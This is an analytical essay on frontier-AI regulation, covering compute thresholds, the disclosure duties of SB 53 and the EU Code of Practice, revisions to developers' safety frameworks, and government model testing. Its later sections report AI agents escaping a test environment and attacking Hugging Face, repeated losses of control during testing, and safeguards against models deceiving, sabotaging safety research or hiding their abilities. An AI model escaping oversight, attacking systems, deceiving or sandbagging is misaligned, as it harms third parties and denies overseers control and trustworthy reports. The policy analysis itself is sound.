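California's final law instead requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes. According to the text that AGORA reproduces, the department must consider whether a company can apply a definition early and simply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold is easier for a company to apply early than for outsiders to verify. The transparency report that SB 53 requires includes a model's release date,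 languages and intended uses, but not its training compute, so an outsider who suspects that a developer has crossed the threshold has to estimate the figure.

### The lines that legislators drew

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European AI Office can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of models above a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, have basic duties on documentation and copyright.

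The American state laws set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's main threshold, and add a revenue test. A frontier developer with gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year counts as large and has heavier duties. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), the bill to amend RAISE, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same numbers as California.

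The FRONTIER Act keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but sorts companies by revenue and AI spending together. The figures below come from the July text by the U.S. House of Representatives, and the rewrite that Trahan summarised in November may change them.

| Law or bill | Test for the model | Test for the company's heavier duties | How the line can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations (a presumption) | None | AI Office can designate models below it |
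| SB 53, California | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | New legislation, after yearly recommendations |
| RAISE Act as amended, New York | Same | Same | New legislation |
| SB 315, Illinois | Same | Same | New legislation |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Same | "Large": over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months. "Very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | An official may raise the compute, revenue and spending figures by rule, but not lower them |

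All the American company tests include affiliates, meaning companies under common control. The federal revenue threshold for a large developer is $50 million over 36 months, or less than $17 million a year, so the spending test mostly determines which companies count as large. The rules also differ in timing. Under the federal bill, a company's status can change on the first day of any month. In California, a company whose annual revenue first passes $500 million during 2027 does not count as large until January 2028, even if it reached that figure in February.

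Under New York's original definition, a frontier model had to exceed both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million at an optimistic rental price, so a model could have exceeded the operations threshold but fallen short of the cost threshold.

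Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's amended law dropped the cost test but still exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research. California has no such exemption. Many universities take in more than $500 million a year, so one that trained a frontier model in California could count as a large frontier developer.

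### Estimating a model's training compute

Engineers commonly estimate the compute of a training run with the formula

C = 6ND,

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A token is a word or part of one. The parameters are the model's weights, and the active ones are those that the model uses for a given token, since some designs use only a fraction of their weights at a time. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

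For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens,

C = 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵.

This model is above the EU's line but less than a fifth of the way to the American one. With a trillion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens,

C = 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶,

which is above both. At Heim and Koessler's price the run would cost about $84 million, so New York's first version of RAISE would not have treated the result as a frontier model.

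Outsiders rarely know N or D exactly. If the larger model really had 800 billion active parameters, C would be 9.6 × 10²⁵ and the American laws would not apply. An outside estimate can show that a model is far above or below a threshold, but it cannot settle a close case.

The developer can check the figure against its hardware records. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, 50,000 chips would take about 13 weeks to perform 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and at 40% of full speed the same run would take about 32 weeks. A cloud provider could confirm the hours of chip use for a regulator, but a company that trains in its own data centres has no outside provider to confirm them.

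### Training after the original run

Because the American total includes later training, reinforcement learning can decide whether a model is covered. Suppose that a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model on text and then 5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The total is

6 × 10²⁵ + 5 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶.

The two stages exceed the American compute threshold only when added together. California and New York also count compute that a company "intends to use", so a developer that plans both stages is covered when it begins the original run.

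Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count only the compute used in the original training run. Fine-tuning then usually took about 1% as much compute as the original run, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. Adding 14% to the model in the example would bring its total to only 6.8 × 10²⁵ operations. They also worried about the burden of measuring compute again each time someone fine-tuned a model. Their advice made sense while later training was small, but in the example later training adds 83% to the original compute. They acknowledged that fine-tuning and other improvements made after the original run could help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by five to twenty. At the top of that range, a model at the EU's threshold would perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

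The EU goes further than the American laws by counting the computing used to produce synthetic data, training material written by another model. If a developer uses 7 × 10²⁴ operations for training and 4 × 10²⁴ for producing synthetic data, the model exceeds the EU's threshold only because the synthetic data counts. The American laws do not mention synthetic data, so a developer near 10²⁶ could argue for leaving that computing out of its total.

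Counting later training can make it unclear who is responsible for a modified model. A start-up might spend a few thousand dollars fine-tuning an open-weight model that somebody else trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing "the person has used", which suggests the start-up is not one. The Illinois bill lacks that phrase, so the start-up's status is more open to dispute there. Cooley advises any company that modifies frontier models to check whether the New York law applies to it.

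### The dispute over compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, a model with fewer errors tends to be more capable, and a more capable model tends to carry more risk, but each step has exceptions. They would use compute only to decide which models deserve attention. Evaluations and risk assessments would then determine most of the safeguards a model needs.

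Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed compute threshold to be useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites her conclusion that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that she raises relevant challenges but misjudges the purpose of thresholds and how existing rules use them.

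I'd put the real disagreement in the cost of mistakes.

 

When a threshold is used as a filter, wrongly including a harmless model is easier to correct than missing a dangerous one. Evaluators can examine the harmless model, and the regulator can then relax its precautions, but the American laws don't require anyone to evaluate a model below the threshold. Heim and Koessler's defence is therefore more convincing for models above a threshold, and Hooker's criticism for models below it. Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. The EU's power to designate models below its threshold partly addresses this objection.

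The problem has grown because developers can now improve results by using more computing each time a model answers, for example by letting it reason at length or make many attempts and keep the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as models above it. Counting the extra computing toward the threshold would not work well, because the same model would then be above it for one customer and below it for another. The paper suggests a second, lower training threshold as a possible fix. It also argues that the problem is limited, because a model as capable as GPT-4 probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal computing without substantial further research.

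### Distillation and efficiency

A developer can also make a small model more capable by training it on a larger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and then distils it into a small one with 2 × 10²⁴. The small model has its own training run, so the American definitions do not appear to add the large model's compute to it. The company is still a frontier developer, but its safety framework has to cover only its frontier models, and the small model is not one. If a different company bought the large model's outputs and used them to train the small model, that second company might have no duties.

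New York's first version, the State Senate's *S. 6953-B*, addressed this gap by covering distillation, which it defined as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. A model distilled from a frontier model would have counted as a frontier model itself if its compute cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's price for compute, $5 million buys about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, so the clause would have covered some models below even the EU's compute threshold. CSIS thinks concern about DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with a reported cost of $6 million, probably prompted the clause.

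The amended law no longer has a clause covering distillation. CSIS suggests that legislators saw that developers might make small, powerful models in other ways, which the clause would have missed. A simpler explanation is that they copied California's definition almost word for word. The possibility of other techniques was a weak reason to stop covering distillation, because legislators could have kept the clause and added a broader test.

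Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine such gaps and recommend ways to close them, because they still value compute as an easy way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. Developers may use distillation to get around a threshold deliberately, but ordinary progress has a similar effect. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, a capability that first required 10²⁶ operations would need 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three, which is below the EU's threshold even though no developer had tried to evade it.

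Efficiency is a reason to lower a threshold over time, but there are also reasons to raise it. Experience may show that models just above the threshold are harmless. Computing also gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that, for machine-learning chips, the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $35 million in 2026, and smaller companies would begin to cross the threshold.

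Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, with at least 180 days' notice. The bill requires this official to consider advances in efficiency, but only Congress could lower the thresholds if those advances made smaller models dangerous.

### How many models cross the lines

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 with more than 10²⁶. The number added each year also rises in the forecast. So many models could strain the agencies that supervise them, especially in the EU, which has no revenue test to exclude smaller companies.

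The count so far is much lower than the forecast. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI tracked three models above 10²⁶ operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. To match the forecast, the number above 10²⁶ would have to double about every six and a half months until the end of 2028, and the number above 10²⁵ about every ten months.

CSIS is probably wrong to conclude from the count that the state laws would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. The newest of the three models dates from July 2025, and the list includes nothing from Anthropic, which The Paypers named among the companies that must register in New York. Epoch AI can count only models whose compute it can estimate, and developers don't have to publish that figure. The count is therefore better evidence that outsiders lack information than that few models have crossed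 the threshold, though some of the shortfall may be real, since companies have found ways to improve models without larger training runs.

New York's register should help a little, because the regulator will publish the names of the companies on it. The public will then know which companies consider themselves covered, but not which of their models crossed the threshold or by how much.

### Covering the company instead of the model

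Dean Ball, whose private certification scheme also focused on companies, developed the idea with the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They proposed that regulation should cover developers based on characteristics of the company, such as its total spending on AI research and development, rather than the properties of any one model.

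Much of the danger comes from how a company behaves, which is one reason to base the test on the company. How it protects model weights, sets rules for internal deployment and treats staff who raise concerns affects all its models at once. A company test also gives developers less reason to keep each training run below a compute threshold. Under the American laws, a developer could train ten models with 9 × 10²⁵ operations each and never become a frontier developer. At Heim and Koessler's price, those runs would cost about $630 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments, so a test based on total spending could well cover that developer.

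No American law has fully adopted this approach. The FRONTIER Act uses spending to sort companies into tiers, but only after they have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with ten models below that threshold would not be covered by the bill, however much it spent. Under a company-based test, someone must also decide which models to examine closely, because a large developer may have dozens and only a few that need it.

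The choice between revenue and spending determines which companies have the heavier duties. The table applies the state laws and the federal bill to three invented companies, each of which has trained one model above the compute line.

| Invented company | Revenue last year | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | "Large" under the state laws | "Large" under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
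| Retailer with an AI team | $50 billion | $150 billion | $300 million | Yes | No |
| Laboratory with a niche product | $20 million | $60 million | $1.2 billion | No | Yes |
| Rich new laboratory with no product | None | None | $3 billion | No | No |

The new laboratory is the most troubling case. It has enough money from investors to train a leading model, and without customers it may do all its work out of public view. The state laws' heavier duties don't apply to it because it has no revenue, and the bill's don't apply because they cover only developers that meet both tests. A test based only on spending, with a $1 billion threshold, would cover the laboratory but not the retailer. Leaving out the retailer matters less if its small budget keeps it behind the frontier.

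The bill could also change the retailer's position under state law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July text from Rep. Trahan's office, the preemption clause targets the three state laws on frontier models. Passing that text could have removed the retailer's heavier duties entirely. The November version might preserve them, because it would leave in force state laws that are more protective.

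Foreign developers raise a different problem, because a regulator may be unable to check their accounts. A laboratory that depends on government money might report no revenue and keep its spending secret. If a foreign developer publishes its model's weights, tests of them give some evidence of what the model can do, and an agency with the power to designate models could act on that evidence without seeing the accounts. The laws may also not reach every foreign developer. RAISE applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no express territorial limit, but California's courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state.

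The state laws add together the revenues of a developer and its affiliates, so a rich parent cannot escape the revenue threshold by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with little revenue. The laws do not clearly add together the group's compute. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 5 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. California's definition of a frontier developer appears to require that a company itself use 10²⁶ operations. Neither subsidiary has done so, although the finished model took 1.1 × 10²⁶. A court might well reject such an artificial arrangement, but the legislature could remove the doubt by counting affiliates' compute as well as their revenue.

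The federal bill has a simpler drafting problem. California defines affiliates as companies linked by control "directly or indirectly", but the July text of the FRONTIER Act mentions only control through an intermediary. Read literally, the bill would count a parent as an affiliate if it owned a laboratory through a holding company, but not if it owned the laboratory directly.

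## Requiring developers to publish how they manage risk

Once legislators have decided which developers to cover, the least burdensome duty they can impose is to make those companies write down how they handle catastrophic risk and let others read it. California's SB 53 is the main example because it has applied since January 2026 and New York and Illinois copied much of it. SB 53 requires three documents.

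| Document under SB 53 | Who writes it | When | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Review at least once a year; publication of any material change within 30 days | Anyone |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with extra contents for large ones | Before or at the deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Anyone |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | California's Office of Emergency Services |

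The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten topics that a developer's safety framework must cover. The developer has to explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, and reviews both before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. Other topics are the use of outside assessors, protection of unreleased weights, response to critical safety incidents, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's controls. The remaining three are recognised standards, internal governance, and updates to the framework.

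The statute requires a developer only to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a company could probably comply with an undemanding answer. Its lawyers also have a reason to promise less, because the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* makes a failure to follow the framework punishable.

The basic transparency report contains little about risk. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under the framework. They can put these in a system card, the technical document usually published with a new model. In 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed amendments that would have made developers disclose when a model exceeded one of their capability thresholds. The final law requires summaries of results,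 which gives developers more room to describe a worrying test without saying plainly that the model exceeded a threshold.

The law exempts the summaries of internal-use risk from public records requests, so the public does not see them. Developers may also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the removed material was a security detail or only embarrassing. A separate rule forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

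### The European Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. A signatory gives the European AI Office its framework and then a report on each such model, generally before the model goes on the market. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

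Unlike SB 53, the chapter also requires a signatory to decide in advance how much risk it will accept and to go ahead with a model only if the risk stays within that limit. The company still chooses the limit, but it cannot exceed it merely by disclosing the risk. However, the public may learn less than it does in California, because signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

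Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the EU AI Act, but has to demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

Some developers now write one document for several regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that addresses both SB 53 and the Code. It covers the Code's category of harmful manipulation, so Californians who read it get some information that only European rules call for.

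### Five questions for a safety framework

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published frameworks and the parts they share, starting with capability thresholds. Because the frameworks look so similar, it helps to check each one for the same things: which capability the company would treat as dangerous, how it will test for that capability, what safeguard it will then apply, who decides whether the safeguard is good enough, and what happens if the safeguard isn't ready.

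The table puts these questions to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, for two of its four thresholds.

| Question | Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |
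| Test | No fixed test | No fixed test |
| Safeguard | Filters on dangerous requests and answers, access controls, attempts to break the safeguards, security controls | Security research, records of all critical development work, checks of the model's behaviour, stronger internal attacks on the safeguards |
| Decision-maker | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same |
| Consequence if safeguards fall short | No automatic halt | Delay if Anthropic clearly leads its competitors, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |

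The threshold for automated research is double the normal rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute as the year before and make their methods three times as efficient. Together these gains equal a 3 × 3 = 9-fold increase in compute. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase in a single year. Doubling the productivity of Anthropic's researchers would not necessarily meet the threshold, because twice the effort may produce less than twice the progress.

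The policy is much weaker on testing. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) used biology to explain the difficulty. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with people give better evidence, but they take so long that a more powerful model is available before they end. This is a good reason not to rely on a fixed set of tests, but it also means that outsiders cannot identify in advance a result that would force Anthropic to admit a threshold had been crossed.

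xAI shows that a company can be exact about tests without being strict. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of the evidence for its AI Safety Index, records that xAI's framework set a limit of less than one answer in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry questions. For loss of control, the limit was a dishonesty rate of less than one in two on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model lies under pressure. A model that lied in 49 of 100 cases would pass.

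Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the directors, must also approve. This is a useful check, but nobody outside the company's governance can refuse approval.

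The fact that the consequence is conditional matters most for automated research, where Anthropic promises to delay only while it has a significant lead. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but a reader can't hold it to a promise to consider something. Google's framework has an earlier trigger. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an "alert threshold" for helping with cyberattacks, set below the level that Google treats as critical. Google responded by testing more often and adding safeguards sooner. Responding to an early trigger burdens a company less than pausing does, so the company has less reason to deny that a model has reached it.

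### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

The main weakness of published frameworks is that developers write the standards they must meet and can rewrite them. The best-known revision is Anthropic's. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model became too capable for the existing safeguards, Anthropic would have to stop until they were adequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge.

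Anthropic's main reason for not keeping its pledge was competition. It said that if it paused alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace of development, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that no company could meet the strictest security standards alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that protection against top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its pledge by defining the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

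Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pledge also discouraged honesty. If crossing a threshold could stop development, the company had a reason to conclude that its model had not crossed it, and the tests were ambiguous enough to allow that conclusion.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish a list of safety goals, called a roadmap, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover its public models and certain internal ones, and must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the revision, but came to think that these additions were valuable and that an honest statement of limits was better than a promise the company would not keep.

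Their criticisms are still serious. A leading developer would have sacrificed a lot by pausing, so a pause would have given governments stronger evidence that the danger was real than another report can. Other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now weaken theirs without adding its new reports. Anthropic could also have made more promises that did not depend on its rivals, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys especially capable models. Competition does not explain why it made so few of these promises, since keeping them would require far less sacrifice than a pause.

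Other critics focused on trust. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no developer's safety promises were worth anything. In a second post, thezvi added that people had relied on those promises when making important decisions.

However, the old pledge always contained an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic did not correct people who believed the pledge was firm. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may likewise adjust its requirements if another company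 releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not rise.

Less prominent changes can matter as much. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that in the first year it finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called that revision minor, but employees with privileged access are among the people best placed to steal a model's weights.

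Companies sometimes make their frameworks stricter. OpenAI began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework after its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, it now requires a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs, although this adds about 20% to their computing costs. The change may well be an improvement, but OpenAI made it only after the attack.

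### Which promises the law makes binding

SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge. A large developer may change its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. It does not have to publish before the change takes effect, so it could apparently work under weaker rules for almost a month before anyone outside the company knew.

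In any case, the pledge was in a different document. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported on 19 December that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, which it did in a new Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy and could go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its internal practice.

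This division benefits the public because a company may experiment with ambitious goals if missing one does not break the law. But it also lets the company leave its firmest promises out of the framework that an attorney general can enforce. The ban on misleading statements gives some protection, since it covers what a developer says in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk. It would apply to a company that claimed to follow a voluntary policy while ignoring it, but probably not to one that openly changed its mind.

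### Evidence on whether developers keep their word

In the most systematic study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined promises that 16 companies made in 2023 and 2024. They divided eight broad commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and searched for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company one or zero on each indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

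The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, while Apple came last with 13%. Companies scored highest on disclosures that helped them sell their products. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

Security for model weights had the lowest scores, with 11 companies on zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible. The other five companies scored at most two-thirds each, so the average could not have exceeded

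(5 × 66.7%) ÷ 16 ≈ 20.8%.

These scores measure published evidence of good conduct, not the conduct itself. A company with excellent but secret security would get a zero. A company could also earn a point for a helpful step that its other actions undermined. Meta received credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although its encrypted messaging prevents the detection of some abuse. Some high scores mean very little. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and related measures for sound and images, partly because half of them did not make models that produce either. The study therefore shows only that outsiders could not confirm 47% of the companies' promises, not that the companies broke them. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were vague and included no way to monitor companies.

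The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose about their data, computing, models and the effects of those models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The index's researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, which may explain some of the fall. Even so, the latest average is not evidence that disclosure will steadily improve by itself.

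The AI Safety Index relies more on expert judgement. Its reviewers grade companies on their safety practices as well as their openness, which makes the grades broader but harder to reproduce. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or lower. The Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework at three of the eight companies, according to the index's evidence sheet.

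### The first alleged breach of SB 53

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, made the first prominent allegation that a developer had broken the law. The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the model was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that at this level the framework required special safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

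OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, responded that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

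OpenAI may have described its original intention correctly. But it published the clarification together with the product that benefited from it, when it could have amended the framework beforehand. Its factual claim is also hard to check because, by its own account, OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied instead on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already ranked first on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

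SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but its penalties section has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework. A court might therefore have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant, even if the company sincerely believed its own reading. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### How much disclosure can do

The argument for relying on disclosure is that legislators do not know which safeguards will work, so they should let developers experiment in public. Anthropic made this argument when SB 53 was about to take effect, praising the law's flexibility and saying that companies could no longer quietly abandon their safety practices as competition grew. Two months later, Anthropic revised its own safety document, and although the law did not govern that document, the revision fits this description fairly well.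 Anthropic explained why it was dropping the pledge, and thousands of words of criticism followed, but the criticism did not restore the pledge.

Public documents let outsiders find mistakes. Readers of Version 3.0 noticed that its threshold for automated research could refer either to faster AI progress or to more productive researchers, and Anthropic fixed the wording in April 2026. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's framework with the company's safety report without needing access to its offices. In both cases, however, outsiders were checking one text against another. When the dispute turned to whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work autonomously for long periods, OpenAI had the best evidence.

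The largest gap is in the coverage of unreleased models. A transparency report is due when a company deploys a model, which is too late to warn anyone about an accident during testing. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, so a quarterly summary to the state could not have warned of it either. Incident reports are due sooner, but they too come after something has gone wrong.

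The same article reports that OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure appears in the state's complaint against the company, filed on 16 November 2026 under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. It counts losses of control that OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The state also alleges that OpenAI's lack of transparency leaves the extent of the danger unknown. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson as saying that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including technical and independent reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

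Developers have sound reasons to keep some facts secret. A detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help someone steal them, and a full description of a biological test might help someone planning a biological attack. But these risks do not justify withholding everything. Wang and colleagues note that at least one company had published evidence for every indicator of weight security, which suggests that the others could disclose as much without making theft easier. The number of times agents escaped a company's control and the date staff began using a new model would reveal even less. California could require developers to publish both while keeping the technical details confidential.

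Some developers now say they want more than disclosure. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it said the law should go further (Fortune, 2026). The same article reported an expert's warning that stricter rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks and disclose the results, and giving a government agency the authority to intervene. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, that authority would include the power to stop a release. To make such a decision, an agency would need better evidence than a summary written by the company that wants to release the model.

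## Testing by governments before and after release

A government can get better evidence than a developer's own summary by testing the model itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured models' hacking abilities since 2023. Its American counterpart, CAISI, had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October 2026. Both agencies test unreleased models with the developers' consent and also examine models already on the market.

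### How a government tests a model

Government testers can download an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model decides what access they get. An important part of that decision is whether to switch off the filters that surround the public version. With the filters off, testers measure what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting around the filters, instead of measuring the product that customers will get.

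The testers then choose which dangerous capabilities to examine. CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Each subject needs its own tests, and a widely distributed test becomes less useful because models can learn the answers in training. CAISI therefore worked with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, on 600 chemistry questions that no model had seen. Of the roughly 30 frontier models tested, the typical model answered half the questions correctly and the best answered two-thirds, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models usually answered even when they had identified a risk that someone could use the answer to do harm.

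The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. A model with one attempt and a small computing budget will look weaker than the same model with good tools, repeated attempts and plenty of time, so testers who skip this step will underestimate what the model can do.

Testers also need a comparison to interpret a score. They can compare a model with its predecessors or estimate how long a human expert would need for the same task. In chemistry and biology, they often look for "uplift", which is how much more a novice can do with the model than without it.

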